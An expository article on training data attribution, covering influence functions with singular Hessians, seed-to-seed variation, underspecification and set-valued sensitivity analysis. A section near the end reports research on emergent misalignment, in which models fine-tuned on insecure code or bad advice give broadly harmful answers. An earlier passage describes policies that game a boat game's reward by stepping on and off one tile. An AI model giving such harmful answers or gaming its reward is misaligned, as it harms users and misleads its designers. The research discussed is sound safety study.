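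Masiha and colleagues add a small constant to the Hessian because eigenvalues that are zero on the solution set become near-zero beside it. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes the usual practice for networks, which is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix and then add damping. The Gauss–Newton matrix is an approximation that leaves out the curvature of the network's own outputs and has no negative eigenvalues for standard losses. The paper reports that this approach tends to work well in practice. At (1.01, 1), though, the Gauss–Newton matrix has an eigenvalue of exactly zero, so the size of the answer along the corresponding eigenvector again depends on the damping.

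### Why training drifts instead of jumping

Adding an example with weight 0.001 can make the exact minimiser jump to a distant solution. Gradient descent takes a long time to get there, so the trained model does not jump in practice.

Start at (1, 1) with a learning rate of 0.1. The original example keeps a + b close to 2, while the new one pulls the weights along the line towards (0, 2). The curvature in that direction is only about ε/2, or 0.0005. Each step therefore covers about 0.1 × 0.0005 = 0.00005 of the remaining distance:

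| Steps | Value of a |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.995 |
| 1,000 | 0.951 |
| 10,000 | 0.606 |
| 100,000 | 0.007 |

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, derive a general expression for this drift by differentiating through the training steps. They treat the average gradient and Hessian as constant during a stretch of T steps with learning rate η. In a direction with curvature σ, the response to a unit pull is then

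(1 − e^(−ηTσ)) / σ

When σ is large, this is close to 1/σ, as in the influence function. As σ goes to zero, it approaches ηT, so the response in a flat direction is finite and grows with the length of training.

For 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, ηT is 100. The flat part of the pull on a is −½, which contributes −50 to v₁, and the curved part contributes −¼, so v₁ is −50.25. Multiplying this by ε gives a predicted fall of 0.050. The actual fall is 0.049.

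The expression behaves much like damping with γ = 1/(ηT), which is 0.01 here, and the damping table also lists −0.050 for that γ. A damped estimate can therefore be accurate for a training run of a certain length but far off for the minimum.

### Why a unique minimum is not enough

Weight decay removes the flat direction. With the penalty (λ/2)(a² + b²) and λ = 0.01, the loss on the single example has one minimum, where both weights equal 2/(2 + λ), or about 0.995. The curvatures are 2.01 and 0.01, so the Hessian is invertible. The loss is also smooth and strongly convex, and every condition for the influence function holds.

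At this minimum the model predicts 1.990 at input (1, 1). The example's gradient is −0.00995 in each weight and points along the direction with curvature 2.01. Dividing the gradient by this curvature gives −0.00495 as the predicted change in a when we delete the example. After the deletion only the penalty remains, and its minimum is (0, 0), so the true change in a is −0.995, 201 times as large as predicted.

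The derivative itself is correct. The error comes from extending it in a straight line to full removal. If s is the example's weight in the loss, with s = 1 for full inclusion and s = 0 for deletion, the exact minimiser is

a(s) = 2s / (2s + λ)

| Example's weight s | a with no penalty, trained to convergence from (0, 0) | a with λ = 0.01 | Straight-line prediction for λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
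| 1 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.993 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.952 | 0.991 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.990 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.990 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.990 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.990 |

The curve is almost level until very little of the example's weight is left, and then it drops. When the example has lost 99.5% of its weight, a is still 0.5. The slope is 0.00495 at s = 1 and 200 at s = 0. Without a penalty, the drop becomes a jump at s = 0 and the slope is zero everywhere else, which is the zero the formula gave earlier for deletion. Weak weight decay smooths the jump slightly, but the drop stays close to s = 0.

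The influence estimate was much more accurate for the mean of four numbers in the first section, because each number supplied only a quarter of the curvature. Here the example supplies 2 of the 2.01 units of curvature along (1, 1), or 99.5%. This share is Cook's vₖ, or leverage. Dividing the influence estimate by 1 − vₖ, as Cook did for least squares, multiplies it by 201 and gives the exact answer.

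*Rescaled Influence Functions* applies this correction to each example and adds up the results when several are removed together. For models such as logistic regression, the correction takes little extra computation. A closely related method takes a single Newton step, which solves the same linear equation using the Hessian of the remaining loss. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* notes that this step is exact for quadratic losses. In our example the remaining curvature is 0.01, so the step is −0.00995/0.01 = −0.995, which is correct. With λ = 0, the same calculation becomes zero divided by zero.

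The penalty restores a unique minimum by selecting one member of the solution set, so the corrected answer also depends on which member it selects. As λ shrinks, the true effect of deletion approaches −1, which matches the effect under gradient descent from (0, 0). Gradient descent from (3, 0) with no penalty gave an effect of +0.5. No value of λ reproduces that result, because the penalty always pulls the weights toward zero.

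The uncorrected formula is accurate only when the penalty λ is so strong that the model no longer fits the data. The true change is (2 + λ)/λ times the predicted change, so λ has to be 20 for the true change to be only 1.1 times the prediction. At that strength, the model outputs 0.18 on its training example instead of 2.

Experiments with logistic regression show a milder version of this trade-off. *Rescaled Influence Functions* compared the predicted and actual effects of removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples from five image, text and audio datasets. The plain influence formula typically underestimated the effects, while the rescaled version stayed close to them. In a task separating dogs from fish, with 2,048 weights and 1,800 examples, the plain formula became accurate only under strong regularisation.

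The paper also added mislabelled images to a training set, such as a car labelled as a truck, and estimated the effect of removing them. The plain formula tended to underestimate this effect too, which is a problem because finding bad examples is one of its main uses. The error may also distort a developer's ranking of examples, because the missing factor depends on each example's leverage.

Overparameterisation makes the gap worse but isn't required for it. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* analyses logistic regression on Gaussian inputs with far more examples than weights. When one random example is removed, the influence function's average error is roughly √d times the Newton step's, where d is the number of weights, ignoring logarithmic factors. These results cover only convex models.

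### The same flat curve in trained networks

Networks have a counterpart to the level stretch of the table. Developers sometimes use importance weighting, which makes certain examples count for more in the loss. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) found that in networks without regularisation, the importance weights mattered less and less as training went on. An L2 penalty and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, each restored some of their effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not.

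The two-weight model behaves in the same way. We train it from (0, 0) without a penalty, at a learning rate of 0.1. After 10 steps, a is 0.893 if the example has full weight and 0.183 if it has a tenth of that. After 1,000 steps, a is 1.000 in both cases. The example's weight determines how fast the model fits it but doesn't affect the final value of a.

Under cross-entropy, the weights of a linear classifier that separates the classes keep growing instead of reaching a minimum, so the comparison is not exact. Their direction approaches the one that separates the classes with the widest margin, regardless of how much each example counts in the loss. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) builds on this tendency to explain the fading effect in deep networks.

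The effect of reweighting examples also depends on the loss. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proves that, for linear classifiers, the solution that training converges to depends on the example weights if the loss falls off polynomially rather than exponentially. So fitting all the data does not by itself make a model insensitive to reweighting, and one has to check which solution the loss and optimiser lead to.

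### The three cases in general notation

The altered loss is L(w) + εp(w), where p is the term that the change in the data adds. If example k is deleted, p = −ℓₖ. If an example is added, p is its loss. If a label is changed, p is the rate at which the loss changes with the target. The gradient g = ∇p(ŵ) is the sum of g₀, its component along the flat directions, and g₁, its component along the curved ones.

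The product Hv never has a component along a flat direction, whatever v is. The equation Hv = −g can therefore be solved only if g₀ = 0, and in that case its answers are

v = −H†g + u, for every u with Hu = 0

| Change to the data | g₁ | g₀ | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New label | not zero | zero | −H†g plus any flat movement |
| Deleted example, fitted exactly | zero | zero | any flat movement, including none |
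| New example at (1, 0) | not zero | not zero | none |

If the flat directions are the tangent directions of the solution set, g₀ is the slope of p along that set. When this slope is not zero, the change to the data makes some of the equally good solutions better than others, and even an arbitrarily small ε moves the exact minimiser elsewhere. When the slope is zero, the solutions remain equally good to first order, and something outside the equation has to determine u.

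Arbel and Mairal's condition for gradient flow describes the same difference geometrically. It requires that, near the starting point, all the pairs (ε, w) at which the gradient of the altered loss is zero form a smooth manifold. The manifold's dimension must equal the number of parameters describing the change plus the number of flat directions, which is 1 + 1 = 2 in the two-weight model.

For the label change, with δ in place of ε, the pairs form the plane a + b = 2 + δ, so the condition holds. For the new example, the pairs consist of the whole line a + b = 2 at ε = 0 and the single point (0, 2) at every other nearby ε. Together they form two crossing lines, which have one dimension fewer than the condition requires.

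For the deletion, the pairs satisfy (1 − ε)(a + b − 2) = 0. Near ε = 0, where we take the derivative, they form a plane and the condition holds. At ε = 1, the example is gone and every setting of the weights is a solution, so a second plane crosses the first. The derivative at ε = 0 gives no information about this crossing, and a model retrained from its initial weights can end up anywhere on the second plane.

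## Do equally good solutions behave differently?

Two settings of the weights can fit the training data equally well because they compute the same function. The difference in weights is then redundant and has no effect on behaviour. Two settings can also agree on the training examples but differ on other inputs. The data alone then do not determine what the model does on those inputs, and a training example's effect on that behaviour depends on how training arrives at a solution.

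The hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1 is an example of the first case, because all its points compute the same function. The line a + b = 2 is an example of the second, because its points give the same output at input (1, 1) but different outputs at (1, 0).

### A test for whether the data determine a measurement

A measurement m is constant on the solution set if m(w) = m(w′) for any two solutions w and w′. Nobody can check every pair, but calculus offers a substitute when the solution set is a connected manifold. Move along the set on a smooth path w(t). The measurement changes at the rate

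dm/dt = ∇m(w(t))ᵀ w′(t)

and w′(t) always points in a tangent direction. So m is constant exactly when its gradient has no component along the tangent directions at any point of the set.

On the line a + b = 2, the tangent direction is (1, −1). The prediction at input (x₁, x₂) has gradient (x₁, x₂), and the dot product of the two vectors is x₁ − x₂. The data therefore determine the prediction only where x₁ = x₂, at multiples of the training input. The solutions differ less on inputs that resemble the training data, where this product is closer to zero. Between the solutions (0, 2) and (2, 0), the prediction changes from 1.8 to 2 at (1, 0.9), from 0 to 2 at (1, 0), and from −2 to 2 at (1, −1).

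Passing the test at one point does not guarantee that all solutions behave alike. For example, the squared error on a test input (1, 0) with target 1 is ½(a − 1)². Both this error and its gradient are zero at the trained weights (1, 1), so it passes the test there, but the error is ½ at the solution (2, 0). Any test loss that the trained model happens to minimise will pass in the same misleading way. The test also cannot compare separate pieces of a solution set, such as the two branches of the hyperbola.

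For large networks, researchers have to sample solutions. They can retrain with different random seeds, which set the initial weights, the order of the data and other random choices. This gives an idea of which solutions training tends to pick. They can also start from one trained network and move along its flat directions, which can find solutions that training rarely or never reaches.

### Underspecification

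D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These predictors have to match on new examples but, unlike members of the solution set, need not fit the training data exactly.

Underspecification differs from structural failure, in which the training data lead every good model to rely on a misleading feature. For example, one skin-lesion classifier relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks helped predict the diagnosis in the training data, so a model had to use them to score as well as possible, and retraining with another random seed would not have helped. In an underspecified problem, a model that ignores the misleading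 feature would score just as well, but nothing in the training pipeline favors that model.

Structural failure should therefore give models trained the same way the same defects, while underspecification gives them different ones. D'Amour and colleagues looked for these differences using stress tests, which compare a model's performance across subgroups, on shifted data, or on altered versions of the same input. Their models differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The models performed about equally well on held-out data, but their stress-test results varied in every application studied, including medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

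### Is the variation between runs harmless?

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, came to a more reassuring conclusion about ordinary test accuracy. Jordan trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. But the runs that scored higher by luck were hardly better models, since the quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test images beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points.

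The errors behaved almost like independent coin flips. If a share εᵢ of runs misclassify image i, and errors on different images are independent, then accuracy on n images has a standard deviation of

√(Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)) / n

This predicts a variation of 0.145 points, nearly all of what was observed. Jordan estimated that accuracy on the whole distribution of such images, rather than a finite test set, varies by only 0.033 points.

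Average accuracy is stable across runs because thousands of disagreements on individual inputs cancel out. That stability is useful for comparing average accuracy, but much less useful for data attribution, which often measures the model's output on a single input. In Jordan's experiment, 36.2% of the runs classified one particular test image correctly, and 60.7% got another one right. Someone who asks which training examples made the model classify that first image correctly is asking about an outcome that most runs on the same data did not produce.

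Jordan also found two exceptions. In 1,000 runs on ImageNet, a larger image dataset, accuracy varied by 0.034 points on the ordinary distribution but by 0.257 on a set of sketches. Fine-tuning the language model BERT-large was also unstable, with a standard deviation of 2.08 points, ten times that of the smaller BERT-base. D'Amour and colleagues were worried about shifted data like the sketches, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

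### Language models trained with different seeds

Language models trained from different seeds also reach nearly the same average loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a model with 300 million parameters from several seeds and found a standard deviation in loss of about 0.008. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes and found training largely stable, with some exceptions. Results on the grammatical tests in *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) also usually varied little between seeds. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst of three seeds was 0.020, although the gap was 0.160 or more in a tenth of the conditions.

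Comparing individual predictions reveals more disagreement. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models trained with different random seeds gave to the next token (a word or part of a word), at sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Early in training, the models grew more alike as they learned how common each word is. They then diverged as they began to use context, even though every model's loss kept falling. The larger models slowly grew more alike again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. On rare tokens, the models ended further apart than at initialisation. The comparisons used text of the kind the models were trained on, so models can disagree even within the training distribution where examples are scarce.

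Differences between equally good solutions grow on unfamiliar tasks. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers on addition problems up to length 35 and tested them at length 40. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that generalised well and one that did poorly, so hardly any models had an accuracy close to the average for their size.

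A similar split appeared in a more realistic setting, when the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained language model, were reset with 80 different random seeds and training continued from each reset. When multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the new training data, one cluster of models scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format, while the other scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. Once the share of questions passed 20%, the split disappeared and all 80 models scored around the guessing level or above. The seed therefore mattered only when the data contained too few questions to teach the format reliably.

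Speech recognition models that perform almost equally well on one dataset can differ widely on another. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech language model to 460 hours of audiobook recordings with six seeds. All six runs started from identical weights, so the seed mainly affected the order of the data and which units were randomly switched off during training. The share of words the models got wrong varied by 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobook speech, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different speech collection. The seed that did best on the audiobooks did worst on Common Voice.

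When Ginjala and colleagues trained for three passes through the data instead of one, the spread between seeds in their main fairness measure rose by a fifth, so short training probably doesn't explain why the runs differed. Increasing the data to 960 hours and making it more varied reduced the effect of the seed but did not eliminate it.

None of these experiments isolates the solution set, because the models had not fitted their training data exactly. They show that training can produce models that score almost the same on familiar data but behave very differently on other data. Whether a path of equally good weights connects those models cannot be determined from these results.

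### Moving along the flat directions

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) follow such a path in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*. Their method starts from a trained network, the anchor, and looks for networks with nearly the same outputs. It replaces the training loss with a function-matching loss, half the average squared difference between the new network's outputs and the anchor's on a fixed set of inputs. This loss is zero at the anchor, and its Hessian there has no negative eigenvalues.

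The method then repeats two steps. First, it moves the weights a short way within the null space, counting a direction as flat if its curvature is below a small fraction of the largest curvature. Second, it takes a few steps of gradient descent on the function-matching loss to undo any drift in the outputs. If the loss is still too high, the method recomputes the null space at the current weights, because the flat directions can change as the weights move.

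The walk can be random or can aim to increase some quantity φ. For a steered walk, the researchers use the direction

(I + H/μ)⁻¹ ∇φ

where H is the Hessian and μ is the cutoff for flatness. This is a practical version of the gradient test, since it keeps the part of the gradient along flat directions and shrinks the rest. In the model with solution line a + b = 2, let φ be the weight a, so its gradient is (1, 0). With μ = 0.01, the formula leaves the flat part ½(1, −1) alone and divides the curved part ½(1, 1) by 201. The resulting direction is about (0.502, −0.498), which runs almost exactly along the line.

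Huang and colleagues first tried this on small recurrent networks, which process a sequence by updating a hidden state. The networks had to remember three bits. Ordinary training produced networks with eight stable resting states, one for each combination of bits. After a random walk from one of these networks, the resting states had disappeared. The hidden state now drifted within eight separate regions, but the outputs stayed correct. Walks steered towards different internals produced networks that differed more internally from the starting network than independently trained networks did, even though their weights had changed less. Some of these networks also behaved differently outside the normal task. One was less robust to disturbances of its hidden state, and another gradually lost its memory during long waits.

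They then adjusted the weights of a vision transformer with 22 million parameters to make its internal representations as different as possible from the anchor's, while keeping its outputs matched on 512 images. The weights changed by only 1.3% in norm, and accuracy on ImageNet, which was not used in the adjustment, fell by less than one percentage point. They compared representations using a score for how similarly two networks arrange the same images relative to one another. By this score, the altered network was less similar to the anchor than any other trained vision model they tested, and even than an untrained network.

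The extreme value is less surprising because the walk was steered to lower this score. But a second similarity measure that the walk did not target also fell, and both measures fell on new images too. Some structure survived, since the pairs of images that the altered network represented as most similar still resembled each other in content and colour, though no longer much in spatial layout.

In a game environment, Huang and colleagues preserved a reward rather than the outputs. A simulated boat earns points for entering certain tiles in the clockwise direction, but the designers want it to go around the track. The researchers trained ten policies on actual progress, and all ten followed the track. They then walked away from each policy while holding the points roughly constant. Three of the ten walks ended at policies that stepped on and off a single tile, collecting points without making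 any progress.

These walks show that very different networks exist close to a trained one, but not that training would be likely to find them. Networks that nearly agree on a finite set of inputs may still disagree on others.

### When hidden differences matter later

Models that give the same outputs can differ internally in ways that affect what they learn next. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but never on the cities' coordinates. They then fine-tuned each model to compute angles between lines joining cities. In the fine-tuning data, each question used cities that were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test questions mixed the two groups.

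The final pretraining losses fell within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Median accuracy on unmixed questions was 0.89, which gave little indication that a model might do poorly on mixed ones. Changing the seed for fine-tuning mattered much less than changing the seed for pretraining, except in borderline models.

Yang and Park then tested whether the internal representation was responsible. They trained two poor models to imitate a good model's internal activations before and during fine-tuning, and the poor models' accuracy on mixed questions rose to 0.28 and 0.27. When the poor models imitated the good model's outputs instead, the predictions became more similar but accuracy remained at 0.07. This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation between representations and results would be. Yang and Park also reproduced the transfer in two language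 models with 160 and 410 million parameters, but only when they copied the deeper layers.

Even solutions that compute exactly the same function can respond differently to further training. Suppose a model's output depends on its two weights only through their product, w₁w₂. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) then compute the same function, since both products equal 1. When we train on a new example, a small gradient step changes the product in proportion to w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the first pair and 100.01 for the second. The same step therefore changes the second model's product about fifty times as much.

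### Narrow and broad solutions in fine-tuning

The choice between solutions matters for safety when a model is fine-tuned on harmful data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. A model trained on the medical data could fit the data by giving bad advice only on medical questions or by giving bad advice on everything. The training examples contain only medical questions, so they do not directly penalise the broad solution.

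Ordinary fine-tuning can nonetheless favour the broad solution. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues (2026) found it much easier to reach than the narrow one, judging by measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues tried to reach other solutions by varying how the learning rate rose and fell while they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the financial advice. They looked for pairs of runs in which the one with the lower training loss was also clearly better aligned. They found no meaningful gap in alignment, and the small gaps they saw shrank as they collected more test answers. In most of their experiments, misalignment grew as the training loss fell. This suggests that changing the learning-rate schedule is not enough to select a narrow solution, although all the runs may have ended in the same region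 of weight space.

Stopping training early can produce a model that has learned the task without becoming broadly misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each, and compared them with models fine-tuned on secure code. With both seeds, two models became significantly more misaligned than their secure counterparts, and three more did so with only one seed. In these seven runs, the last saved model without significant misalignment had learned 93% of the coding task on average. One DeepSeek model reached 100% by step 8 of 40 and became misaligned only afterwards.

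The early model may still have a higher training loss than the final one, so its high task score does not show that the two fit the training data equally well. The narrow model could be a stage on the way to the broad one rather than an equally good alternative. The disagreement between seeds is also weaker evidence than it seems. For one Llama model, the excess misalignment on a ten-point scale was 0.99 with one seed and 2.06 with the other. Both values were positive, though only the larger was statistically significant.

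Solutions can also be more or less broad. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that fine-tuned models gave less malicious answers to prompts that the original model represented as further from the fine-tuning data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. When they rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, with the same content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) similarly traced an apparently rapid return to good behaviour largely to differences in response length. How far misalignment spreads therefore depends heavily on details of the data, and those details must be held fixed before a difference between narrow and broad solutions can be attributed to which one training produced.

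### Which claims about a model are safe?

Claims about one particular set of weights don't depend on whether other weights fit the data equally well. If a developer tests a released model on a million inputs, the results describe that model either way. The same is true if a researcher finds eight stable resting states in a trained network. Other equally good solutions are a problem for claims about training, such as the claim that the task requires those resting states or that a dataset produces honest models.

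Claims about a network's outputs on exactly fitted training examples are secure, because every solution gives the same outputs there. In experiments, claims about average performance on familiar data are usually reliable too, provided training is stable. Claims about single predictions, subgroups, unfamiliar inputs, internal mechanisms or behaviour after further training need evidence from more than one solution. For example, Ginjala and colleagues studied one measure of the gap in error rates between ethnic groups. With 460 hours of training data, two systems trained once each had to differ by more than 0.30 on that measure before the difference exceeded what a change of random seed could produce.

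A claim about the effect of changing the data compares two sets of solutions, one for the original data and one for the changed data, so the measurement must be constant within each set. In the two-weight model, the prediction at (1, 1) meets this requirement when the example's target changes, but not when the example is deleted, because nothing then constrains the weights.

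## Can one follow the whole set of solutions instead of one point?

If a dataset does not determine a single solution for the trained weights, we can still ask how the whole set of solutions changes with the data. We write x for the training data and S(x) for the set of solutions. The map S is called set-valued because it assigns a set of solutions to each dataset. Rockafellar and Wets (1997) treat minimisation this way from the first chapter of *Variational Analysis*, where minimising a function returns the set of all points at which it reaches its lowest value. That set may contain one point, many or none.

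### The lowest achievable loss

One quantity stays well defined when the minimiser jumps, namely the lowest loss that any weights can reach. Let L(w, ε) be the loss after a change of size ε to the data, and let V(ε) be its lowest value. Danskin's theorem, from 1967, gives the slope of V on each side of zero. It requires the weights to stay in a closed and bounded region, and L and its derivative with respect to ε to be continuous. Then

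slope of V to the right of 0 = the minimum of ∂L/∂ε over all w in S(0)

slope of V to the left of 0 = the maximum of ∂L/∂ε over all w in S(0)

All members of S(0) have the same loss at ε = 0. When ε rises slightly, the best weights lie near the members whose loss rises most slowly, and when ε falls slightly, they lie near the members whose loss drops fastest.

We can add an example with input (1, 0), target 0 and weight ε to the two-weight model, whose solutions form the line a + b = 2. To satisfy the theorem, we restrict both weights to between 0 and 3, which leaves the segment from (0, 2) to (2, 0). The derivative ∂L/∂ε is the new example's loss, ½a², which ranges from 0 to 2 along the segment. At ε = 0, V therefore has a right-hand slope of 0 and a left-hand slope of 2.

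The slope of 0 means that some solution, here (0, 2), already fits the new example perfectly, but the trained model may be elsewhere. At (1, 1) the new example has a loss of ½, so the training loss rises at rate ½ if the weights stay fixed. The exact minimiser jumps from (1, 1) to (0, 2), but this jump does not affect V.

The theorem is even less informative about deleting an example that the model fits exactly. The example's loss is zero on the whole solution set, so both slopes are zero however the deletion changes the model. The theorem also covers only the loss being minimised, not the range of other measurements over S(ε), which depends on how S(ε) itself moves.

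### How far apart are two solution sets?

Dontchev and Rockafellar, in *Implicit Functions and Solution Mappings*, set out the tools for describing that movement. The distance d(w, C) from a point w to a set C is the distance to the nearest point of C. The excess of C beyond D is the largest such distance from C to D:

e(C, D) = the supremum of d(w, D) over all w in C

The excess depends on the order of the two sets. In the example above, S(ε) is the single point (0, 2) for every small positive ε. That point lies on the old segment, so the excess of the new set beyond the old one is 0. The excess of the old set beyond the new one is the length of the segment, about 2.83. The Pompeiu–Hausdorff distance is the larger of the two excesses.

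Continuity likewise has two parts. S is outer semicontinuous at x, or continuous from above, if whenever datasets approach x and their solutions converge, the limit is a solution for x. It is inner semicontinuous, or continuous from below, if for every sequence of datasets approaching x, each solution for x is a limit of solutions for those datasets. In the example, S is outer semicontinuous. It is not inner semicontinuous, because S(ε) contains no points near (1, 1) when ε is small and positive.

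Dontchev and Rockafellar show that if the loss is continuous and the weights stay in a fixed closed and bounded region, the lowest loss is continuous in the data and the solution set is outer semicontinuous. This means that solutions for slightly changed data stay close to the original solution set. These conditions don't guarantee inner semicontinuity, which would mean that every original solution has a new solution close to it. An arbitrarily small change to the data can therefore remove most of the solutions, including the one that training found.

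The set of solutions can change abruptly when the variables are unbounded. In one of Dontchev and Rockafellar's examples, the task is to minimise e^(w₁) + w₂² over a region that depends on a number p. At p = 0 the region lies to the right of the origin and the lowest value is 1. For any positive p, however small, the region gains a second piece far to the left, where the function can get as close to 0 as one likes. A network's weights have no natural bound either, so its solutions may also appear or vanish at infinity.

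### A Lipschitz condition and a derivative for sets

The Pompeiu–Hausdorff distance is often too strict for solution sets that extend to infinity. If the input of the two-weight model's only example changes from (1, 1) to (1, 1.01), the solution line tilts slightly. The new line passes within about 0.007 of the weights (1, 1), but it is not parallel to the old one, so the gap between them grows without limit and their Pompeiu–Hausdorff distance is infinite.

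The Lipschitz-like property avoids this by looking only near one solution. Jean-Pierre Aubin introduced it in 1984, and Dontchev and Rockafellar call it the Aubin property. S has the property at data x̄ for a solution w̄ if there are a constant κ, a neighbourhood U of w̄ and a neighbourhood V of x̄ such that

S(x′) ∩ U ⊂ S(x) + κ‖x − x′‖B for all x and x′ in V

where B is the ball of radius 1. In words, take any two datasets near x̄ and any solution near w̄ for one of them. The other dataset must then have a solution within κ times the distance between the datasets.

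Two solutions for the same data can differ in whether they have this property. Dontchev and Rockafellar give a map whose set of solutions at y contains 0 for every y, and also 1 + √y when y is at least zero. At y = 0, the solution 0 has the property but the solution 1 does not, because it disappears when y is negative and moves away infinitely fast at first as y rises from 0.

The matching derivative comes from the graph of S, which is the set of all pairs (x, w) with w in S(x). In school calculus, the derivative is the slope of the tangent to a graph. The graphical derivative keeps every tangent direction. For a change of the data in direction μ, it is the set

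DS(x̄ | w̄)(μ) = all v such that (μ, v) is tangent to the graph at (x̄, w̄)

A pair (μ, v) is tangent if there are steps τₖ shrinking to zero, with μₖ approaching μ and vₖ approaching v, such that w̄ + τₖvₖ is a solution for the data x̄ + τₖμₖ. If S has a single smooth value, this set contains only the ordinary derivative. At the solution (1, 1) of the two-weight model, it reproduces the three failures of the influence equation:

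| Change to the data | Graphical derivative | Length of its shortest member |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the target | all v with v₁ + v₂ = 1 | 0.71 |
| Reduce the example's weight | all v with v₁ + v₂ = 0 | 0 |
| Add an example at (1, 0) with target 0 | empty | infinite, by convention |

A line of answers is therefore no longer a defect, because the whole line is the derivative. If the derivative is empty, there is no nearby solution after the change.

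The shortest lengths in the last column give a test for the Lipschitz-like property. Dontchev and Rockafellar prove that, if the graph of S is closed near the point in question, S has the property exactly when these lengths stay bounded over all unit changes and all nearby points of the graph. As the nearby points approach the one in question, the least upper bound on the lengths tends to the smallest possible κ. When the derivative consists of all the answers to the influence equation, its shortest member is the pseudoinverse answer. So κ measures the least that the weights must move to remain a solution when the data change, which may be much less than they actually move.

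### A worked example: a curve that shifts

Wang, Wang and Ban, in *Set-Valued Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), apply these tools to networks. They change the training inputs but not the labels. Their smallest example is a model that predicts w₁w₂x, trained on input 1 with target 2 and input 2 with target 4. Both training examples require w₁w₂ = 2, so the solutions form a hyperbola, and the trained weights are the point (1, 2) on it.

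They then reduce the inputs to 0.8 and 1.6. An exact fit now requires w₁w₂ = 2/0.8 = 2.5, and the second example gives the same value, so the whole curve of solutions moves outwards.

To estimate the move from the old solution, differentiate the condition that the gradient of the loss is zero. Using the sum of the two squared errors, each multiplied by ½, the Hessian at (1, 2) is

H = 5 · (2, 1)(2, 1)ᵀ, with rows (20, 10) and (10, 5)

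The input changes are −0.2 and −0.4, and together they change the gradient by −2 · (2, 1). The shift v must cancel this, so 5(2v₁ + v₂) = 2, which gives

2v₁ + v₂ = 0.4

Every point on this line is an estimated shift. The pseudoinverse picks the shortest, (0.16, 0.08). The table compares it with other choices:

| Shift v | New weights | Product w₁w₂ | Loss on the changed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 2) | 2 | 0.4 |
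| (0.16, 0.08), pseudoinverse | (1.16, 2.08) | 2.413 | 0.012 |
| (0.1, 0.2) | (1.1, 2.2) | 2.42 | 0.010 |
| (0, 0.4) | (1, 2.4) | 2.4 | 0.016 |
| (0.7, −1) | (1.7, 1) | 1.7 | 1.024 |

The first two losses match those that Wang and colleagues report, and their other estimated solutions have losses of about 0.01. None of the shifts reaches a product of 2.5, because the line is tangent to a curved path. The last row is also on the line, but so far out that the loss is higher than with no shift. The derivative describes the new set only near the old solution.

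Wang and colleagues give κ as 0.2, but calculating it directly gives 0.4. The inputs moved by a distance of 0.447, so a κ of 0.4 gives a radius of movement of 0.179, close to the reported value of about 0.178. A κ of 0.2 would give a radius of only 0.089. The radius of 0.179 is a first-order estimate, and the exact distance from (1, 2) to the new curve is 0.215. Their algorithm also specifies the Pompeiu–Hausdorff distance between the old weights and the estimated set, which is infinite when the estimated set is a line. In the example, they use the shortest distance instead.

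### Do the theorems cover singular Hessians?

Wang and colleagues prove three theorems about fully connected ReLU networks trained with squared error to an exact fit. The first gives the graphical derivative as the set of all solutions v of the linear equation

Hv + (∂R/∂xₖ)μ = 0

where R is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the weights, and μ is the change to the input xₖ. This is the influence equation for a changed input, with all its answers kept. The second theorem asserts the Lipschitz-like property for each layer when one input changes. Its constant is the size of the output's slope in the input, divided by the size of its slope in that layer's weights. The third extends the result to changes in all N inputs, with √N times the largest of the single-input constants.

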